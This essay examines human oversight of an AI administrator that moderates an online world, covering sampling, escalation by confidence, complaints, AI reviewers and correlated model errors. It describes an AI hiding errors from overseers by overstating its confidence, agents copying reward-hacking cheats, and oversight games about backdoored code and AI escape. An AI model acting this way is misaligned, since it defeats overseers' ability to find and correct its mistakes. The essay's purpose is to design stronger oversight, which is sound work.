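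The best reply is that a sample can lead to a remedy for people outside it. If reviewers discover the fault with gifts on the tenth day, the company can search its records for every suspension that followed such a gift and reopen them all. This helps up to 2,000 players, including those who never complained. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray make a related point about government agencies in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). When an agency repeats a mistake across many cases, individual appeals leave many of the errors undiscovered, but data on all its decisions can show where it keeps going wrong.

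Reopening cases takes time too. Suppose the search finds 6,000 suspensions, of which 2,000 were mistakes and the rest involved real fraud. Reading them all would take 300 hours, more than a full day's work for all forty reviewers. The company could restore every account at once, but that would let 4,000 fraudsters back in. It might reasonably restore the accounts but block large trades on each one until someone has read its case.

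The reply fails when an error doesn't share a cause with others. If the administrator misreads one sarcastic message, finding that mistake doesn't lead reviewers to anyone else's case. Reopening a case also does little for a player who has already missed an event they spent months preparing for. These people need another way to reach a reviewer, such as a complaint.

### What has to follow a failed sample

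A failed sample works as a veto only if it stops something. In a factory, the rejected batch stays in the warehouse, and inspectors may check every item in it. The AI administrator's decisions have usually taken effect by the time a sample fails, and there are far too many to check one by one. The veto therefore has to remove the administrator's power to make more decisions of the failed kind and reopen past decisions with the same fault.

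The halt should be automatic. If the tenth confirmed error only triggers a memo to a manager, the manager can ignore it, as the veterans' judges could. It would be better for the administrator to lose the power to suspend accounts unless a senior person signs a reason for keeping that power in place. This is the reverse of the rule for the Polish counsellors, who had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the machine.

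The people who draw the sample and count the errors should not report to the team that built the administrator, and their bonuses should not depend on finding few errors. Otherwise the company will probably get an accuracy figure as misleading as the veterans' Board's.

The builders should also face a penalty when a sample fails. In the US Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, a federal agency sampled states' payments and withheld money from states with too many errors. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Decision No. 1332* concerns an appeal by four states that stood to lose a total of $2.76 million for the 1981 fiscal year. A company's engineers would no doubt dispute a penalty too, so both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as an error.

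Finally, the company needs a rule for restoring the administrator's power to suspend. Engineers can run the corrected administrator without letting its suspensions take effect while reviewers check a fresh sample. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Reading those cases takes 15 hours. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases without an error. An administrator that is wrong in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases would pass the 3,000-case test only 5% of the time, but it would pass the 300-case test about three times in four.

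## Can the cases that need a person be picked out?

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, even though some are far more likely to be wrong than others. Escalation instead sends selected cases to a person. The trigger can be the system's uncertainty, a fixed rule (such as having a person read every permanent ban) or a complaint.

### When is a doubtful case worth a review?

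In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should pass a case on instead of deciding it. Under Chow's rule, a case goes to a person when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of a review:

*(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review*

where p is the chance that the machine is right. Suppose that wrongly suspending a player does 20 times as much harm as a review costs. The administrator should then send a person every suspension it is less than 95% sure of. If wrongly deleting a joke does only twice as much harm as a review costs, the limit for jokes is 50%.

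The administrator can follow this rule without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review is a fifth as bad as an error. The machine should then decide any case it is more than 80% likely to get right, whether the exact figure is 88% or 96%.

But the forty reviewers have time for only 4,800 cases a day, however many the rule selects. If it selected 100,000, the company would have to rank them by how much good a review is likely to do and send only the top 4,800. If all errors do equal harm, this means ranking the cases by confidence, lowest first. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that such a ranking can work even if the confidence scores are too high or too low, as long as they are in the right order. *Cost of postselection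 in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's results, describes diminishing returns as a system holds back more cases, so the first cases sent to reviewers help the most.

### When the reviewer is worse than the machine

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every review, but reviewers make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a system also learns where its reviewers go wrong. They imagine a program that is bad at recognising an unpigmented form of melanoma. Under Chow's rule it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

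In the simplest version, from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system decides a case itself if it is more likely than the expert to be right, and otherwise defers. Suppose the administrator is right about 70% of doubtful fraud cases and 90% of doubtful harassment cases, while reviewers are right about 60% and 95%. Chow's rule would send reviewers the fraud cases first because the administrator is more likely to be wrong about them, but reviewers would make those decisions worse and improve only the harassment decisions.

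Mozannar and Sontag also argue that a system should learn to decide and to defer at the same time. If engineers first train it to be as accurate as possible on every case, it may use much of its limited capacity on cases that reviewers would handle well anyway, instead of specialising in the cases they get wrong.

To use this method, the company needs records of its reviewers' decisions and of what the right decisions were. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain and tested their method partly on simulated decision-makers. Reviewers also get tired, leave, or come to trust the machine more, so a system trained on last year's decisions may send the wrong cases to this year's reviewers.

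### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 10,000 decisions made with 95% confidence, about 500 should be wrong. If 1,500 are wrong, the system is overconfident.

Miscalibration effectively moves the limit in Chow's rule. If the limit is 95% and the administrator overstates its chances of being right by four percentage points, it keeps cases it has only a 91% chance of getting right. If it understates its chances, it sends reviewers cases it should have decided. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected loss. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong.

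A model that is well calibrated on familiar cases may not be on new ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research showing that a model's confidence can be unreliable when the questions come from a different source. In the online world, the administrator might be well calibrated about ordinary trades but almost certain that a new kind of gift is fraud.

An average can also hide large errors. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications, and as much as 27 points too high for some judgments of whether online comments were toxic. A company that checked only the average would think the model was ready to moderate messages.

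### The errors nobody sees

Suppose the administrator sends its 4,800 most doubtful cases to the forty reviewers each day, and these contain 1,200 of the day's 5,000 errors. If the reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they correct 960 a day. If they caught the same share in a random sample of 4,800 cases, they would correct about four.

If reviewers veto 1% of the correct decisions they read, that adds only 36 wrongful vetoes. A detection rate of 80% is also more plausible among these cases than in a random sample, because one in four is wrong.

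However, the administrator was confident about the other 3,800 errors, so no person sees them. They are spread over almost 5 million decisions, about 1 in every 1,300. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 24% of the day's errors. The company could hire more people and lower the limit, but if the administrator ranks cases well by how likely it is to be wrong, each additional group of cases will contain fewer errors than the last.

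Even 24% requires a very good ranking, since fewer than one decision in a thousand has to contain almost a quarter of the errors.

### Do language models know when to ask?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real human decisions, including loan approvals and Wikipedia comment moderation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In 66% of the combinations of model and type of case, the model overestimated its own accuracy.

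The models also differed greatly in their threshold for passing a case to a person. GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases to a person when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how cautious it would be, so a company that replaces one model with another could greatly change its reviewers' workload without meaning to.

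Some models benefited more than others from being told how much worse an error was than escalating. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned more. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, barely improved until it had both this information and time to reason.

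Training the Qwen model to calculate the expected costs worked best. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of task it had not trained on, when the prompt told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up its own estimates and chose correctly about 84% of the time. It had learned to apply Chow's rule but still couldn't supply the probability the rule needs.

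Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less caution. The models they tested could answer a question or decline, and the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when they had stated much lower confidence.

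Both studies tested GPT-5-nano and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These were among the more cautious models when they could pass a business decision to a person, but they rarely declined to answer an exam question. A company therefore has to test a model on the kind of decision the company needs made, with the instructions it will use.

Wang and colleagues got better results when they asked each model for its confidence and used a fixed formula, instead of the model's own decision, to determine whether to accept its answer. This reduced every model's losses on the hardest test. At high penalties, however, every model still scored below zero on average, which is worse than declining every question. The formula can't correct for a model that is very confident in wrong answers.

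Newer models have replaced most of those in these two studies. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) found two leading models better calibrated than its human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The test used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.56 at 75%. A system gets its best average score by reporting its true chance of being right.

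A model's stated confidence may also partly reflect something other than accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' confidence was more closely related to whether they later chose to submit their answers than to whether those answers were right.

### Sorting mammograms

The best evidence for escalation comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

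The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women each. They called back about the same share of healthy women for more tests in both groups.

The sorting probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists could see the scores. Taking away a second reader would not normally help find more cancers, so the marks and scores are a likelier explanation. The trial tested the sorting, marks and scores together, so it can't separate their effects.

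Sorting could still have done harm if it led a lone reader to miss cancers that a second would have caught. Some of these would have appeared as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. After two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference may be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

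Escalation is well suited to medicine, especially breast screening. Pathology reports and a cancer registry eventually showed whether most decisions were right, but no registry records which players in the online world were suspended fairly. Eleven of the trial's sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The AI also had to reduce the work by less than half, whereas people can read only about one in a thousand of the online world's decisions.

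The most important difference is that at least one radiologist still read every woman's scan in the trial. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that the AI system used in MASAI correctly classifies only about half of interval cancers. If nobody had read the low-scoring scans, any cancers the AI scored too low would have been missed at that screening. Even a human reader may be less careful after seeing a low score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. Sánchez also notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

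### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can catch errors that the system is confident about. A company could require people to review decisions that are severe, such as permanent bans, and hold for review any trade that cannot be undone.

Such rules also catch many correct decisions. If 40 of the day's 2,000 bans are wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 bans an hour comes across one error every two and a half hours. The same reviewer would come across five errors an hour among the administrator's most doubtful cases. Reading bans is the better use of time only if a wrongful ban does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a typical error among the doubtful cases, which is plausible if most of those cases concern single messages.

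Unfamiliar situations should have their own rule because the AI's confidence is least reliable in them. For example, if people read the first 100 suspensions involving any new feature of the online world, they would have a good chance of discovering on the first day that the administrator was mistaking gifts for fraud. But someone has to notice that something is new. A rule tied to software releases would miss a new kind of joke, or a new meaning that players have given to an old word.

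Players can also learn the rules. If people check every trade above $500, a fraudster can make six trades of $400.

### Complaints

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks a sample of what agencies do for problems. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report problems, and then responds. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, so a shortage of patrols doesn't prove that it neglects oversight.

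McCubbins and Schwartz also thought fire alarms were more effective than patrols, according to graduate students' notes on Wikisum (*McCubbins and Schwartz*). Congress often states its goals so vaguely that a patrol may not recognise a violation, whereas a complaint identifies a particular person an agency has harmed. In the online world, a rule against "disruptive behaviour" may be too vague for a reviewer to spot a wrongful suspension in the records, but the suspended player can explain what happened.

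Complaints can also reveal errors the administrator was confident about, because players can complain regardless of how sure it was. If players complained about 10% of the 3,800 such errors, reviewers would hear of 380 a day. They would have to separate these from the complaints of players who were rightly suspended but also want their accounts back.

Bawn (1994) argues in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that Congress has more reason to believe a complaint if making it takes money or effort, if the person would be penalized for lying, or if the person is known to want the same things as Congress. A company could charge players a deposit to complain and refund it if the complaint is upheld. But the deposit would discourage innocent players with little money, and might not discourage fraudsters with a lot at stake.

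US health insurance data shows that few people complain even when they would probably win. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. Patients often need a plan's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. People appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed.

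Appeals changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million denials that weren't appealed were wrong. If appeals would have succeeded at the same rate for those, about 2.9 million more would have been overturned. The true number is probably lower, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to deny them at first. The figures cover all denials, whether or not a machine played a part.

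Appeal rates also varied between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. An insurer may have few appeals because it makes good decisions or because it makes appealing difficult. Success rates are a little more informative. Kaiser's patients won 51% of their appeals, while patients at Centene, another insurer, won 95.5%. Centene's high rate is a reason to look closely at its denials, but it doesn't prove that the ones nobody appealed were equally bad.

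The insurers also approved 48.7 million requests in full, and patients had no reason to appeal an approval, even if the treatment was unnecessary. In the online world, a player who gets away with fraud won't report it, and the victim might, but only after noticing the loss. The company therefore needs to make it easy to complain, both for people the administrator punishes and for people harmed when it fails to act.

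Some people in Europe have a legal right to contest a decision, and their objections can alert reviewers to errors, but they have to know about the decision and have the time and confidence to object. If the people who object are mostly experienced and fluent, reviewers will learn least about the errors that affect everyone else.

### When the system chooses what its overseers see

Escalation by uncertainty creates a conflict of interest, because the administrator decides which of its own decisions people will check. This can cause trouble even if the administrator isn't dishonest. If the company retrains it to avoid vetoes, it can do so either by making better decisions or by reporting more confidence in bad ones, which keeps reviewers from seeing and vetoing them.

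If the administrator became confident about half of the 1,200 errors it used to escalate, reviewers with the same detection rate would correct 480 errors a day instead of 960. Vetoes would fall by almost half, and managers who watched only vetoes would think the administrator had improved.

The company has a similar conflict, since every escalated case takes three minutes of a reviewer's time. A manager who needs to cut costs can lower the administrator's limit from 95% to 90%, and no player will know.

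One remedy is to use triggers that the administrator doesn't control. Separate software should apply the fixed rules to the original records, such as the amount of a trade, rather than to the administrator's description of them. Otherwise, the administrator could avoid the rule on permanent bans by issuing 50-year suspensions. Complaints should go straight to the reviewers. A second AI system could flag cases too, but it may be confident about the same errors.

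Another remedy is to check some of the cases that the administrator did not escalate. Suppose the reviewers use 500 of their 4,800 daily reviews for a random sample of these cases. If a bad update makes 1 in 100 confident decisions wrong, they can expect to review about five of the errors on the first day. They would give up at most about 100 corrections a day among the escalated cases, and probably fewer, because they would drop the least doubtful ones.

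But random checks are poor at revealing that the administrator is gradually becoming less candid. If it stopped escalating 600 errors, the number nobody sees would rise from 3,800 to 4,400. In a month of random checks, the reviewers would expect to open about 13 cases with errors instead of 11, a difference they could easily put down to chance.

The company can test for this more directly by giving each new version of the administrator several thousand old cases for which reviewers have already established the right answer. Engineers then count how many of its mistakes it would have escalated. This takes no reviewer time, so the company can run the test before every update, but the cases have to stay out of the administrator's training data. The company should also stop rewarding the administrator for avoiding vetoes. Rewarding it according to its Brier score on cases with known answers would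 instead penalize it for claiming to be sure when it was not.

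## Can other AI systems do the reviewing?

Forty people can't read the millions of decisions that the administrator doesn't escalate, but a second AI system can. In delegated review, an AI reviewer reads every decision and approves it, blocks it or flags it for a person. People then supervise the AI reviewer instead of reviewing each decision themselves.

Using AI reviewers raises the share of decisions reviewed from less than 0.1% to 100%. How much this helps depends on what share of the wrong decisions they catch and how many correct ones they flag by mistake.

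### More flags than people can read

Suppose the AI reviewer catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of correct ones. Each day it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 errors, but also about 25,000 of the 4,995,000 correct decisions. Only about 15% of these 29,500 flags are justified. Reading them all would take about 246 people, but the company has forty, who can read 4,800 a day.

If they choose flags at random, those 4,800 contain about 730 errors. If the company lets the unread flags through, the roughly 3,800 errors among them take effect even though the AI reviewer found them. If people recognise 80% of the errors they open, they correct about 590 a day, fewer than the 960 they corrected when the administrator sent them its most doubtful cases.

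A less sensitive AI reviewer could do better. Suppose its detection rate falls to 60% and its wrongful flag rate to 0.03%. It then produces about 4,500 flags a day, two-thirds of them justified. People can read every flag, and if they still correct 80% of the flagged errors, they correct 2,400 a day.

OpenAI made a similar trade with an AI system that reviews programmers' code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a somewhat lower detection rate because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In their account, a comment is worth making only if

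*P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

When only 15% of flags are justified, reviewing them makes sense only if correcting an error is worth more than 6.5 times the cost of a three-minute review, even if false alarms do no other harm.

By October 2025, OpenAI's system was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't show what share of errors the system caught, because the figure doesn't include errors it missed.

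The company that runs the online world could also let the AI reviewer block decisions without asking anyone. On the more sensitive setting, the reviewer would block 4,500 errors and 25,000 correct decisions a day. That might be acceptable for trades if players can appeal to a person, but blocking a correct suspension leaves a fraudster free to continue.

### Delegated review in use

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and change certain files. When it requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent can approve or deny the request in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved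 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

At that rate, 5 million decisions would produce 1,500 questions a day, which the forty reviewers could answer in less than a third of their time. But the 99% approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

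Delegated review can also fail because the AI reviewer has too little information. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, an academic conference, in which AI wrote reviews of the submitted papers. A second model checked these reviews for problems, and people inspected every review it flagged. The second model didn't have the papers, so it had little chance of catching a plausible review that misdescribed its paper.

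The best-known comparison with human approval in real use comes from Anthropic, whose automated check for Claude Code stopped far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 paid testers did. The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

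Anthropic did not randomly assign users to manual approval, and people may choose it for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off the automated check and verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manually approved sessions could contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well.

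The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either kind of session goes wrong. The model that did the grading may have missed the same kinds of harm as the automated check, which would make the check look better than it was. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer might catch 90% of errors in a general test but far fewer of this administrator's errors. Suppose it misses half of the administrator's errors because both systems misunderstand the same things, and catches 90% of the rest. It then catches only 45% of the errors and misses 2,750 a day. The number of flags falls by only 8%, to about 27,200, so a manager watching that number might not notice a problem.

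Adding reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps. A second reviewer raises the detection rate from 45% to 49.5% at most, and no number of them can raise it above 50%. Each one also adds wrongful flags.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

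Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on this measure:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

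"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for those models' accuracy. The study measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

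Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, one will also be wrong in about 60% of the cases the other gets wrong. An AI reviewer could therefore realistically miss half of the administrator's mistakes.

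The same study calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are worth 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about two when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

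By the same measure, human panels were worth between four and six judges. But the answer treated as correct was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared would not have counted as an error. This makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

### What makes an AI reviewer more independent?

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, so buying the AI reviewer from a different company may do little to make its errors independent. Weaker open models made much more independent errors. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on one set of questions, but the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time there, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On safety questions,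 the enlarged panel was right more often than those three, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

Other studies are more encouraging about using a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking by a model from another family helped more than self-checking. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

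Several different reviewers can also catch more errors than a single reviewer. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a group of models found 83.3% of the errors planted in papers, while the best single model found 71.6%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that a model had written. That model and another company's model, reviewing once each, found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% when the original model reviewed twice. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

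A reviewer built on the same model as the system it reviews can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the reviewer has a narrower task and can look up evidence for one claim that the original model never checked. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, uses the same model as its code-writing agent. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written code and 53% of those on human-written code. These figures don't include errors that both the writer and the reviewer missed.

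Shared errors may be most common where an answer depends on a convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that models from four families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 hard science questions but on none of 530 maths problems. In one case, all four gave an amount of energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Content moderation depends heavily on convention, so an AI reviewer from another company may well mistake a harmless joke for harassment just as the first system did. For suspected fraud, giving the AI reviewer the full trading history and the player's explanation would probably help more than using another company's model.

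### When agents copy one another

AI agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to cheat to pass it. 4% of agents cheated when a shared record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

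In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated too. Reversing an approval later also only partly prevented copying. A note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

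If copies of the administrator consult a shared log of past decisions, one mistaken approval by the AI reviewer could set a precedent for all of them. The company might prevent this by removing vetoed decisions from the log, though Vaid did not test this. The company should also keep the AI reviewer from seeing how other agents judged similar cases, at least until it has reached its own verdict.

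### Can a weaker system check a stronger one?

Reading 5 million decisions a day is expensive, so the company may want a cheaper, weaker AI reviewer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of oversight through four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated general ability using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

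With an overseer 400 points weaker than the model, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. But these are simplified games, and the stronger model played to win. An administrator that misreads a trade isn't hiding the mistake, so a weaker reviewer has a better chance of finding it.

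Checking something can also take less work than producing it. OpenAI found that its code reviewer could catch many known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. The test included only problems people had already confirmed, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches problems that are hard for people to see.

### Helping people find faults

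An AI system can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to a person, who can often confirm a fault more easily than find one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people noticed more flaws in a model's answers when they could read critiques written by a model.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

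The kind of help an AI gives human reviewers can matter as much as whether it helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini and judged 87.7% of them correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the 280 sentences the AI was least sure of, and to 91.3% when they could also see the search results and quotations it had found. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. With practice, they improved enough that even the search results and quotations no longer helped.

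The forty reviewers should therefore get the trading records behind a fraud flag, but not a message that the player is 94% likely to be guilty. Good evidence might also shorten each review.

### Who holds the veto?

An AI reviewer that can block decisions holds the veto over each one, which leaves people with a veto over the reviewer. To use it, they have to find out when the reviewer is failing.

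Human reviewers can't check the AI reviewer by reading only its flags, because the errors it misses are among its approvals. Suppose they spend half their time on a random sample of approvals, or 2,400 a day. If the AI reviewer catches 90% of errors, about 1 approval in 10,000 is wrong, and a month's sample contains about seven errors. If it has the blind spot described earlier, about 1 in 1,800 is wrong, and the sample contains about forty. People who can recognise these errors would see the difference within a month. Sampling and planted errors work here much as they do for the administrator.

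People also need the authority to suspend the AI reviewer and a plan for what happens next. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and a company's administrators can turn the check off. This fallback is workable when one programmer takes over the approvals for one agent. In the online world, forty people can't take over 5 million decisions, so suspending the AI reviewer must also suspend the administrator's most harmful powers, which would otherwise go unchecked.

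A third AI system could check the AI reviewer, but then somebody has to check the third one. Engels and colleagues model a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Several small steps can work better than one large one, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time, assuming that the systems fail independently.

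The chain of AI reviewers can end with people because the sample they need to check doesn't grow with the number of decisions. They can compare a sample of the last AI system's approvals with the original records, however many systems came before it. They need the records themselves because a summary written by one of those systems may leave out whatever the system failed to notice.

### Does this preserve human control?

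The case for delegated review is that it moves human control to a higher level. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents suggest changes, while accountable people make the final call on any that alter a recorded decision or an agreement between parts of the system. People then spend their effort on a few important choices instead of many small changes. In the online world, they would define fraud, decide which powers need a check and choose when to halt the administrator. This could satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control.

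People can also keep a direct veto over the decisions they care about most. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who uses the automated check in every session but has set it not to approve messages to other people.

The argument against using an AI reviewer is that supervisors may come to depend on it for nearly everything they know about the administrator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who get a persuasive explanation from an AI assistant might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Staff who see only flags and charts will also get little practice at judging ordinary cases. They might keep the power to suspend the AI reviewer but never have a reason of their own to use it.

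Delegated review helps even less when a player wants an answer from a person. If one AI system suspends the player's account and another approves the suspension, the decision is still solely automated under Article 22. The company would still need people to hear appeals.

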